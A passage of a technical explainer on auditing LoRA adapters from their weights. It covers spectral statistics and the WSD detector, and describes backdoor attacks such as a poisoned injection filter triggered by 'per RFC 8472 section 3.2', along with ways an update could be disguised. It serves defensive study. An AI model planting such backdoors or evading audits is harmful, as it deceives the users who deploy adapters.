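# Auditing low-rank adapter updates directly from their weights

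## What a low-rank adapter is and what it means to audit one

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's original weights. People train adapters to specialize a general model in areas such as medical questions or computer code, and often publish them as separate files that anyone can attach to a copy of the same model. Auditing an adapter means finding out what it will do to the model before relying on it. The adapter file consists almost entirely of numbers and includes none of the training data.

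### The update

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers learned in training. A weight matrix W₀ turns an incoming vector x into the outgoing vector h = W₀x. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part moves information between tokens using four matrices (the query, key, value and output projections), and the MLP part processes each token's vector separately.

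Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In full fine-tuning every entry of every weight matrix may change, so each new speciality costs a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the pretrained matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and add an update ΔW that is the product of two thin matrices:

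h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r in advance and usually keeps it small. Training changes only A and B, while the weights of the pretrained base model stay frozen. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. In practice, the software also multiplies BA by a fixed scale, α/r, which changes the size of the update but not its directions.

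A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix trains r(d + k) numbers. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full matrix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same figures. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues shrank the file needed for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting only the query and value projections at rank 4.

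LoRA became popular because it saves storage, but its geometry matters more to an auditor. The update depends on the input only through Ax, which is a list of r numbers. Multiplying Ax by B gives a weighted sum of B's r columns. So whatever the input, a rank-16 update can change the outgoing vector in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

Users can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding BA to W₀, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original. Anyone who has the original W₀ can still subtract it from the merged matrix to recover ΔW, apart from rounding error.

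### How adapters travel

Making an adapter now takes little skill. A training script needs only two extra commands to use LoRA through Hugging Face's PEFT library, according to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) put the number of adapters on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and datasets, at more than 10,000 in January 2024. Two years later, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put the number of LoRAs in the hundreds of thousands. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, a single popular adapter can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, and *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) notes that such sites generally have no dedicated check for backdoors in LoRA files. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues,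 2024) had already warned that sharing adapters gives an attacker an easy way to spread a harmful one.

The user downloads a pair of matrices for each adapted weight matrix and a short configuration file that records the rank, the scale and the name of the base model. The uploader writes the description on the page. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026) that hubs rarely hold the original training data. Even where an uploader names a dataset, the user cannot confirm that the uploader added nothing to it.

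An adapter's description can be wrong without any malice. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) searched the Hub for adapters to two base models and sampled 80 of them. Only six (7.5%) both declared the right base model and contained an update of more than negligible size. That figure makes the Hub look worse than it is, because the search ranking shaped the sample and because an adapter made for version 0.2 of a model counted as a failure when the search was for version 0.3, though it may work well on version 0.2. One of the failures studied closely was listed on its page as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Adding it to a merge of four sound adapters lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 61.5% to 38.1%.

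### Backdoors and the numbers used to describe them

Much of the research on auditing adapters concerns backdoors, a kind of deliberate harm. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger and the behaviour is called the payload. In an example from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the trigger is the token "cf" and the payload is the output "HACKED". Sun and colleagues define a backdoored model as a function that returns its normal output when the trigger is absent from the input x and the harmful output when it is present. The normal output matters as much to the attacker as the harmful one, because users are unlikely to keep an adapter that does its advertised job badly.

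The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, offers a case small enough to follow in full. The adapter turns a model of 1.5 billion weights into a security filter, which labels each prompt as an injection (a text meant to hijack an AI system) or as benign. Lelle took 546 ordinary training examples and added 25 poisoned ones, in which an injection began with the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and carried the label "benign". He then put the same words in front of the 60 injections in the test set. The filter passed all 60 as benign, an attack success rate of 100%. Without the trigger its accuracy over the whole test set was 95.7%, exactly that of an adapter trained with no poison, so an ordinary accuracy test would have told the two apart no better than a coin. The clean adapter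 also had an attack success rate, of 1.7%. It made a mistake on one triggered injection in 60, and for this reason the rate needs a clean adapter beside it for comparison. (These figures come from one training run each. Further runs with slightly fewer poisoned examples gave success rates that varied a good deal.)

A detector gives each adapter a score, with higher scores meant to indicate a more suspicious adapter. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two poisoned adapters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned adapter scores higher in five of the six possible poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

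To act on a score, however, someone has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the detector in this example catches one of the two poisoned adapters and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of clean adapters it flags, is one third. At 0.7, the rate drops to zero and the detector still catches one poisoned adapter. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would have separated that particular collection without error, which is a weaker result than separating it with a threshold chosen beforehand.

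Even a low false-positive rate is a serious problem on a large hub. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters are poisoned, and a detector catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 1,100 adapters, and ten out of eleven of them are clean. A rate of 1% is also hard to establish. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues held out 50 clean adapters for each base model in their tests, which is a respectable number for the field, but a detector that flags none of 50 could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 6% (the usual 95% upper limit).

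### The auditor's position

The assumptions about what the attacker and the auditor know and can do are largely the same across the studies. In Lelle's version, the attacker controls the training data and the whole training procedure, can test the adapter for as long as they like, and publishes it with any description they choose. The attacker cannot change the user's software or the base model, which is public and which the user can verify by its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The auditor has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, but not the training data, the trigger or the payload. Lelle also assumes the auditor knows the adapter's advertised task and can run the model. Sun and colleagues assume less, giving the auditor access to the adapter's weights but no information about its task or training settings.

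The assumption that the base model is clean matters here. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that a backdoor already in the base weights tends to survive adapter training, more so than full fine-tuning. In such a case, an audit of the adapter would correctly find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is in the base weights.

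An auditor in this position may be asking any of three questions, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An auditor can test whether an adapter is unusual by computing some numbers from its weights, such as how far one direction dominates the rest, and comparing them with the same numbers for other adapters. The result depends on which adapters are in the comparison group. An adapter may stand out because it was trained badly or meant for a different base model, and a poisoned adapter may not stand out. Detectors trained on labelled examples make a narrower comparison, testing whether the adapter resembles known poisoned adapters more than known clean ones.

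To determine what an adapter does, the auditor needs evidence linking its weights to behaviour. For example, the evidence might show that one direction of the update responds to citations of internet standards and pushes the filter towards "benign". A high suspicion score does not provide that link.

*What can the auditor rule out?* This is the hardest of the three questions because the answer has to cover every possible input, including those nobody has tried. It can occasionally be answered. Aharon and colleagues found a supposed coding adapter whose update had a total Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all its squared entries) of 0.02, where four working adapters ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. On ten test prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same with and without the adapter. An update that small has very little room to change the model's behavior, although a guarantee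 would also need a limit on how much the later layers can magnify a small change. This argument doesn't work for an update of ordinary size, and Aharon and colleagues say that an adapter can pass their checks and still contain a backdoor.

### Reading the weights or running the model

A static audit inspects the adapter's weights without running the model. The alternative is behavioural testing, in which the auditor sends prompts to the adapted model and examines its outputs. Behavioural testing directly observes the behaviour people care about, but ordinary tests will miss a backdoor that activates only on a particular trigger phrase, because there are too many phrases to try. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases.

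An auditor can sometimes detect a backdoor with a phrase that only resembles its trigger. Lelle's poisoned filter responded to references to any RFC (the numbered documents that define internet standards), with an average attack success rate of 96%. But citations of the same form from other bodies, such as ISO, worked only 17% of the time, so an auditor who tried only those would have seen little. Lelle also built a behavioural detector from a fixed set of test phrases and tried it on 34 adapters. When the phrases shared tokens with the trigger, the AUC was 1. When they did not, it was about 0.92, and the detector caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false positives. That is better than one would expect from the argument about 10²⁵ phrases, but it comes from a single-author preprint on small models. A backdoor with a second trigger, made of common English words,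 also responded to none of the other kinds of phrase in the set.

Testing with prompts can miss accidental faults as well. Aharon and colleagues ran the adapter made for the wrong version of Llama on their ten short prompts and found that it changed the model's predictions no more than legitimate adapters did. The comparison of names in the configuration file revealed the mismatch immediately.

A static audit doesn't need to guess the trigger, because whatever the trigger activates must already be in the weights. It also takes little enough compute to run on thousands of files. But it doesn't observe behaviour directly, so the auditor has to know what harmful weights look like, and that knowledge may hold for one base model and fail for another. A weight statistic that separated Lelle's adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model had an AUC of only 0.65 on a larger model from the same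 family, where his behavioural detector still worked.

### Does small mean simple?

Static auditing rests on the hope that low-rank updates leave less to inspect. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 weight matrices to which users commonly attach LoRA updates. An adapter that covers all of them at rank 16 has at most 3,584 directions, each with an input side and an output side, and a patient auditor with good tools could conceivably inspect them one by one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also hope, more specifically, that a backdoor is usually a simple rule from trigger to response and will therefore dominate the update that contains it.

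An update with few directions need not produce simple behaviour. Each direction is thousands of numbers long, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers on Llama 3 8B. A single direction may also respond to many unrelated inputs, and its effect on the output depends on what the later layers do with it. The paper's main result is stronger evidence that a small update need not be simple. Its method, TinyLoRA, trained only 13 numbers by reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) and brought a model of 7 billion weights within 5% of full fine-tuning on GSM8K.

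In this type of adapter, as *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes it, one short list of trained coefficients multiplies fixed random matrices in every attention and MLP projection. The 13 numbers therefore change every layer, and the update is not limited to 13 directions. The result is evidence against the idea that few trained numbers mean a small change in behaviour, but it leaves open how much a few directions in one matrix can do. Because 13 numbers can hardly contain a method for solving mathematics problems, most of the ability must already have been in the base model, and the adapter only had to bring it out. A harmful adapter could work in the same way, in which case an auditor who understood every number in it would still need to know what behaviour those numbers bring out in the 7-billion-parameter base model.

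## What can be computed from the adapter's two matrices

Many different pairs of the factors B and A stored in an adapter file produce the same update. An auditor who judges an adapter by the size of the entries in B and A, or by how closely they match those of an adapter known to be harmful, can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions.

### Many pairs of factors, one update

Let G be any invertible r × r matrix. Replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A makes no difference to the product:

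(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA.

The adapted model therefore behaves exactly as before, even though every number in the file may have changed. A rank-2 update to a 3 × 3 matrix is small enough to check by hand. Let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that G⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1).

| | Original pair | Pair after applying G |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the left factor | (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (3, 3), (0, 1), (0, 0) |
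| Rows of the right factor | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0) |
| Rows of the product | (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) |

For the new pair, the top row of the product is 3 × (1, −1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0), which is again (3, 0, 0).

If G is minus the identity matrix, every entry of both factors changes sign, so an entry-by-entry comparison would make two equivalent adapters look like exact opposites. If G is ten times the identity, B becomes ten times larger and A ten times smaller, so the size of B alone is not informative. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) treats this rescaling as the simplest case of the problem and finds that even here, most common optimizers (the procedures that adjust weights during training) would change ΔW differently for two equivalent pairs. The choice of factors therefore affects how an adapter learns, but after training, only their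 product affects the model's output.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters by training networks to recover attributes of an adapter's training data from its weights. On image-model adapters trained on photographs of faces, three networks that took the raw factors as input had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.61, while two methods that give the same result for every equivalent pair of factors reached 0.90. When Han and colleagues fed raw factors to their own method, its results fell almost to the level of the raw-factor networks. Removing the ambiguity isn't always enough, though. On language-model adapters trained on text labelled by emotion, the same two methods scored only 0.48 and 0.61. Raw factors can also be useful for some purposes. One raw-factor network predicted adapters' scores on a science test with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.99 for Han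 and colleagues' method.

An audit should therefore rest on quantities that depend only on BA. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) states this requirement formally. For an adapter that changes L matrices, a function of the factors must give the same output for every choice of L invertible matrices, one for each pair. The entries and singular values of ΔW meet the requirement. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the spaces spanned by the two factors also meet it if the factors have full rank. An auditor can therefore use either pair to find which output directions the update can reach, but the spaces alone do not show how strongly it uses them.

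### Singular values and a shortcut for finding them

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes an update as a sum of one-direction pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each vₖ is an input direction and each uₖ is an output direction. All have length 1, the input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ ≥ 0 give the strength of each piece. For an input x, each piece adds uₖ multiplied by σₖ(vₖ·x) to the output, where vₖ·x is the component of x along vₖ. The update in the table has singular values 3 and 1.

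ΔW determines the singular values but does not fully determine the directions. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves their contribution to ΔW unchanged. When two singular values are equal, their input directions can be replaced by any perpendicular pair in the same plane, with matching output directions, so the SVD no longer singles out individual directions. Interpreting an adapter one direction at a time has to allow for such ties.

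Computing the SVD directly means building the whole of ΔW. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoid this with a standard method that they credit to Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2011):

1. Write B as Q_B R_B, where Q_B has the same shape as B and perpendicular columns of length 1, and R_B is an r × r triangular matrix. This is a QR factorization.
2. Factor the transpose of A in the same way, as Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
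3. Multiply the two small triangular matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which has only r rows and r columns.
4. Compute the singular values of M.

Substituting the factorizations gives ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ. The columns of Q_B and Q_A are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying a vector by either matrix maps it into a larger space without changing its length. M and ΔW therefore have the same nonzero singular values. Multiplying the output directions of M by Q_B and its input directions by Q_A gives the corresponding directions of ΔW.

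For the altered pair in the table, the shortcut gives an M with rows (3, 3)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The rows are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, so the singular values are 3 and 1, the same as for the original pair.

For rank 16 and a matrix of size 4,096, the formula from Han and colleagues gives about 2 million operations for the shortcut, against 268 million for the direct route, ignoring constant factors. In their timings, the shortcut took a median of 0.78 milliseconds per pair and the direct SVD took 73 milliseconds, and the resulting singular values differed by only a few parts per million. At that speed, the shortcut takes about a fifth of a second for an adapter with 224 pairs.

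### Spectral statistics

Detectors usually reduce the singular values to a few numbers. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for all the statistics below. The last two columns show each statistic for two updates, one with singular values 3 and 1 and the other with 2 and 2.

| Statistic | Formula | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 2 |
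| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Spectral entropy, H | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | e^H | 1.75 | 2 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 2 |

The largest singular value is the most the update can stretch any input, and the Frobenius norm combines all the singular values into an overall size. The other four describe how evenly the update spreads its strength over its directions. For singular values 3 and 1, the shares pᵢ are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.56. The highest possible entropy for two directions is ln 2, or 0.69, which occurs when the split is even.

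Effective rank and stable rank both estimate how many directions matter, but they can differ considerably. In the (3, 1) case the effective rank is 1.75 and the stable rank only 1.11, because stable rank squares the singular values, which reduces the weight of the smaller one. Some authors also use squared singular values to compute the shares for concentration and entropy, which would raise the concentration here from 0.75 to 0.90 and lower the entropy from 0.56 to 0.33. Pitzalis and colleagues use "energy" for the sum of squares, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute "energy concentration" from singular values that are not squared. A threshold from one paper may therefore be meaningless when applied to a statistic of the same name in another.

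The rank chosen for training also limits these numbers. With r directions, the concentration can't fall below 1/r and the entropy can't exceed ln r. A perfectly even update has an entropy of 2.77 at rank 16 and 4.16 at rank 64, so differences between adapters trained at different ranks may reflect little more than the choice of rank.

The two groups compute kurtosis from different numbers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Some formulas then subtract 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. Pitzalis and colleagues apply it to the singular values. With only two singular values, it is always 1 if they differ and undefined if they are equal. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apply it to the entries of ΔW, which cannot be computed from the small matrix M, so they rebuild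 the full update for this statistic.

Kurtosis of the entries can distinguish updates with identical singular values. The update in the first table has the rows (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A second update with the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0) also has singular values 3 and 1, so every statistic in the second table is the same for both. But the kurtosis of the nine entries is 5.7 for the first update, which has one entry much larger than the rest, and 1.8 for the second.

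### The scale factor

Authors differ on whether to count the scale α/r as part of the update. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) include it in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* and call (α/r)BA the effective update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues define the update as BA alone in their detector, as do Pitzalis and colleagues. The choice doesn't affect concentration, entropy, kurtosis or either kind of rank, because a constant factor on every singular value or entry cancels in their formulas. Including the scale multiplies the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm by α/r.

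The scale comes from the configuration file, and Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists that file's entries. The file can also set a different rank or α for particular layers. One option, rank-stabilized LoRA, replaces α/r with α/√r. With r = 16 and α = 16, the ordinary scale is 1 and the rank-stabilized scale is 4, so the same two matrices can produce an update four times as large. Comparing unscaled norms is safe when all the adapters were trained with identical settings, which is not the case on a public hub. An uploader could also divide B by ten and multiply α by ten, which would shrink the unscaled norm tenfold without changing the model's behaviour.

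### Splitting an update by attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work side by side, each on its own slice of the query, key and value vectors. Since each row of a projection matrix produces one entry of these vectors, each head has its own block of rows. The update for head h is

ΔW_h = B_h A,

where B_h consists of the rows of B that belong to that head. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of a 768 × 768 update with 12 heads, which splits into twelve blocks of 64 × 768. The output projection takes the heads' results as its input, so there the split runs along the columns of A instead.

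The squared Frobenius norms of the blocks add up to that of the whole update, but the singular values of the blocks have no such simple relation to those of the whole. The two small updates with singular values 3 and 1 are again an example, with the first row belonging to one head and the second row to another. In the update with rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the heads have norms of 3 and 1. In the update with rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), each head has a norm of √5, or about 2.24. The squared norms sum to 10 in both updates. Splitting by head therefore shows where an update is concentrated, which the singular values of the whole matrix don't show.

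Pitzalis and colleagues compute the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics for each head, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 32 heads yields 512 numbers in place of 16.8 million entries. Some of the 512 are redundant, since they include both the Frobenius norm and its square, and both the entropy and the effective rank derived from it. The QR shortcut works on each block separately. Where the shapes allow, Pitzalis and colleagues also add each head's query and value updates and measure the sum, which has a rank of at most 2r. The model never adds these two updates, so a statistic of the sum may help a classifier but doesn't describe any operation in the model.

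Heads also matter when an auditor compares adapters made for different base models. Kawamoto and colleagues note that rotating an ordinary attention head's query and key matrices together, or its value and output matrices together, does not change what the model computes. Rotating an update in the same way changes its entries but keeps all its singular values, both overall and head by head. Two separately trained models may well use different internal coordinates for the same job. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate that if these differences are random and every head has an equal share of the update, two updates for the same task have a typical cosine similarity (a measure of how far two lists of numbers point the same way, from −1 to 1) of at most about 0.007 in a model with 12 layers and 12 heads. Matching entries across base models is therefore unlikely to reveal much, even where the adapters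 do the same thing.

### What low rank guarantees

Low rank guarantees that some inputs produce the same output at the adapted matrix as in the base model. In the equation of Hu and colleagues, the adapter adds only the term BAx, so the output is unchanged if Ax = 0. A has only r rows, so the inputs with Ax = 0 form a space of at least k − r dimensions, or at least 4,080 for rank 16 and inputs of length 4,096. In the small example, this space includes every multiple of (0, 0, 1). Replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A leaves the space the same, since G⁻¹Ax is zero exactly when Ax is zero. For any other input, the output at that matrix changes by at most σ₁ times the length of x, where σ₁ includes the scale.

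The adapter can still respond strongly to vectors that occur in the model, even though A ignores 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction would have, on average, 0.4% of its squared length in the remaining 16 dimensions. But the vectors inside a model are not random, and training adjusts A to respond to inputs that matter for the training data, including a trigger if the data contain one. Also, x is an internal vector rather than a prompt, and the weights of A do not directly show which prompts produce it.

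Even a guarantee for every input at one matrix would not extend to the whole model, because the other updates in the adapter change what arrives there. Consider two matrices applied one after the other, with updates Δ₁ and Δ₂:

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Δ₁x + Δ₂W₁x + Δ₂Δ₁x.

If Δ₂W₁x = 0, the second update has no effect on the vector that the base model would produce. The last term can still be nonzero, because the first update may change that vector in a direction that the second update acts on. An auditor who examined each update separately, using only vectors from the base model, would miss this.

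Real models also have nonlinear steps between the matrices, so changes can combine more abruptly. Suppose an MLP unit outputs max(0, z − 1), and its input z is zero in the base model for some prompt. Two updates that each add 0.6 to z leave the output at zero when applied separately, but together they raise z to 1.2 and the output to 0.2. A backdoor with a two-part trigger could work this way, with neither part having a visible effect alone.

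The guarantee covers the whole model in one case. Suppose an auditor runs a prompt through the base model and finds that Ax = 0 for every token at every matrix the adapter would change. The first update then has no effect, so the next one receives the same vector as in the base model and has no effect either, and so on to the output. But this argument covers only that prompt, requires running the base model, and needs exact zeros, which ordinary prompts are very unlikely to produce. Kawamoto and colleagues similarly caution that when adapters are added together, updates at right angles to one another may still interfere in their effect on predictions, and they test for interference by measuring accuracy.

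### Variants and extra contents

All of this assumes an ordinary LoRA adapter, and some related methods change what the auditor needs to measure. QLoRA, which compresses the base model during training, and LoRA+, which trains A and B at different speeds, still produce an update of the form BA. Sun and colleagues explain that AdaLoRA uses three matrices, ΔW = PΛQ, where Λ is diagonal and its entries are meant to be the singular values. Pitzalis and colleagues multiply Λ into one of the other factors and proceed as usual. Recomputing the singular values is safer than reading them from Λ, because AdaLoRA's training encourages but does not force P and Q to have perpendicular directions. AdaLoRA can also give the update to each weight matrix a different rank, which affects the limits on entropy and concentration.

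DoRA makes a bigger difference. It trains a low-rank product BA together with a vector m that sets the length of each column of the final matrix. In the form given by Sun and colleagues, DoRA adds BA to W₀, scales every column to length 1, and then multiplies column j by mⱼ. One can write the result as (W₀ + BA)D, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries mⱼ divided by the length of column j of W₀ + BA. The total change is then

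ΔW = BAD + W₀(D − I),

where I is the identity matrix. The first term has a rank of at most r, but the second can have full rank. If BA is zero and training has doubled every entry of m, every norm and singular value of BA is zero, yet the matrix produces outputs twice as large as before. An input with Ax = 0 no longer comes through unchanged either. The auditor therefore needs the base weights and the vector m as well as B and A. With those, one can apply the QR shortcut to B and AD and examine the entries of D separately.

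Hugging Face's LoRA guide lists three initialization methods that also alter the base weights: PiSSA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA. If the method subtracts a starting product B₀A₀ from W₀ before training, the change relative to the public model is BA − B₀A₀, which can have a rank of up to 2r. In PiSSA, the starting product consists of the top singular components of W₀, so statistics of BA alone could largely describe the pretrained weights.

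An adapter file may also contain trained weights outside any pair of factors. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, users can train and save whole modules alongside the adapter. They can also train biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, in which case switching the adapter off does not restore the base model's behaviour. Newer versions of PEFT can also store trained vectors for individual tokens, and an attacker might use one to make a rare token act as a trigger. These extra weights do not affect BA, so an auditor should list everything in the weights file before computing any statistics, and separately inspect anything that is not an A or a B.

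## What mark a backdoor leaves in the weights

Training an adapter on poisoned examples changes its weights, but it is not obvious which statistics will change. One hypothesis is that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions, because a rule linking one trigger to one response is simple. This would raise the concentration of the singular values and lower their entropy. Another is that learning an extra rule makes the update larger, which would raise its Frobenius norm. Either can happen without the other. For example, if singular values of 2 and 2 become 2.2 and 2.2, the norm rises by 10% and the concentration stays at 0.50. If they instead become 2.6 and 1.1, the concentration rises to 0.70 and the norm hardly changes.

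Two studies from 2026 tested these ideas and reached opposite conclusions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected concentration and built a detector that classified every test adapter correctly. Lelle separated his adapters perfectly by their norms and rejected the concentration hypothesis. Both studies used only adapters that the researchers had trained themselves.

### Five statistics from one layer

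The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, WSD for short, reads only the attention part of layer 21. It works in four steps:

1. Compute five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the entries. This gives 20 numbers for each adapter.
2. Standardize each number by subtracting its mean over a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation.
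3. Multiply each standardized number by a coefficient, add up the results and a constant to get a total t, and convert t into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is a logistic regression, and the coefficients come from fitting it to calibration adapters labelled clean or poisoned.
4. Flag the adapter if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on part of the calibration set.

The calibration set for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. WSD made no mistakes on a separate test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family. An earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama 3.2 3B and added the four attention updates into one matrix before computing the statistics. That detector was right on 97% of its test set, flagging one of the 50 clean adapters and missing two of the 50 poisoned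 ones.

A perfect score does not show that concentration is what distinguishes backdoored adapters. Two of the five statistics measure size, and kurtosis doesn't depend on the singular values alone. In the earlier version, kurtosis had the largest coefficient (0.452), followed by concentration (0.353), while entropy had the smallest (0.042). These coefficients are hard to interpret because four of the statistics come from the same 16 singular values, and a regression could give them different coefficients and make nearly the same predictions.

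The current version also gives an AUC for each statistic on its own, and the strongest statistic differs from family to family. These AUCs ignore direction, so a statistic would get a perfect score whether it was higher or lower in every poisoned adapter than in every clean one. They can therefore show that concentration differs between the two groups, but not that backdoors raise it.

The earlier version works through one poisoned adapter, with a largest singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. No matrix can have all three values. If 8.5 is 92% of the sum of the singular values, that sum is about 9.2, and the Frobenius norm can't exceed it. Perhaps the authors made up the figures to illustrate the procedure. Either way, the example isn't evidence of how concentrated a real backdoor is.

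### What the perfect score depends on

The adapters in this study appear to update only layer 21. The paper's earlier version lists layer 21 as the target for all of them, and the current version's appendix contrasts the "finetuned layer" with the others. At rank 16, four matrices have at most 64 directions between them, which the ordinary task and the backdoor must share. Adapters on public hubs often cover every layer, so a backdoor in one of them could be in another layer. WSD would have nothing to measure in an adapter that left the attention weights of layer 21 unchanged.

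Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose the layer by comparing several positions on a score that averages four measures of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate. They rescaled each measure so that the worst setting they tried scored 0 and the best scored 1, which means the scores aren't accuracies. At rank 16 the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. According to the earlier version, three of the four measures come from the model's internal activations (the vectors it computes while running). So although the finished detector doesn't run the model, its designers had to run models with known backdoors to choose the layer.

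The training data raises a more serious doubt. The clean adapters were trained on eight datasets of instructions, mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension, code and other language tasks. The poisoned adapters were trained with two kinds of trigger (rare tokens and contextual phrases) at three poison rates (1%, 3% and 5% of training examples), but the authors do not name the task taught by the other 95 to 99%. If the poisoned adapters were trained on the same eight datasets in the same proportions, the comparison is fair. If they were all trained on one dataset, the regression could have reached 100% by picking up on differences between datasets rather than signs of a backdoor, and a test set produced the same way would not reveal the error.

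The five statistics also depend strongly on the model family. Averaging them over all the matrices in an adapter gives one list of five numbers per adapter. Across 2,104 adapters, the mean cosine similarity between these lists was 0.322 for two adapters from the same family and −0.154 for two from different families. Poisoned adapters differed from clean ones within each family, but they didn't form a single group across families. Using WSD on a new family therefore requires a new set of labelled adapters for that family.

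### How strong a LoRA update is

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues claim that a backdoor dominates the update that contains it, citing *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026). Luong and Chen studied the reverse arrangement. They put the backdoor in the pretrained weights, trained a LoRA adapter on clean data, and asked why the backdoor survived. The other paper cited for a spectral trace, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), concerns outliers among a network's internal features for poisoned examples, not patterns in its weights.

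The explanation offered by Luong and Chen is that LoRA updates are weak. In the BERT and RoBERTa models they examined, the largest singular value of the update was far below that of the pretrained matrix in every layer. Their theory uses a simple classifier, in which one matrix gives each label a score. Suppose that on a triggered input the pretrained matrix scores the attacker's label higher than the correct one by an amount a, and that the update, before scaling, favours the correct label by b. With a scale of s, the correct label leads by

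−a + sb,

so the backdoor stops working once s exceeds a/b. Writing a and b in terms of the largest singular values gives the threshold

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ,

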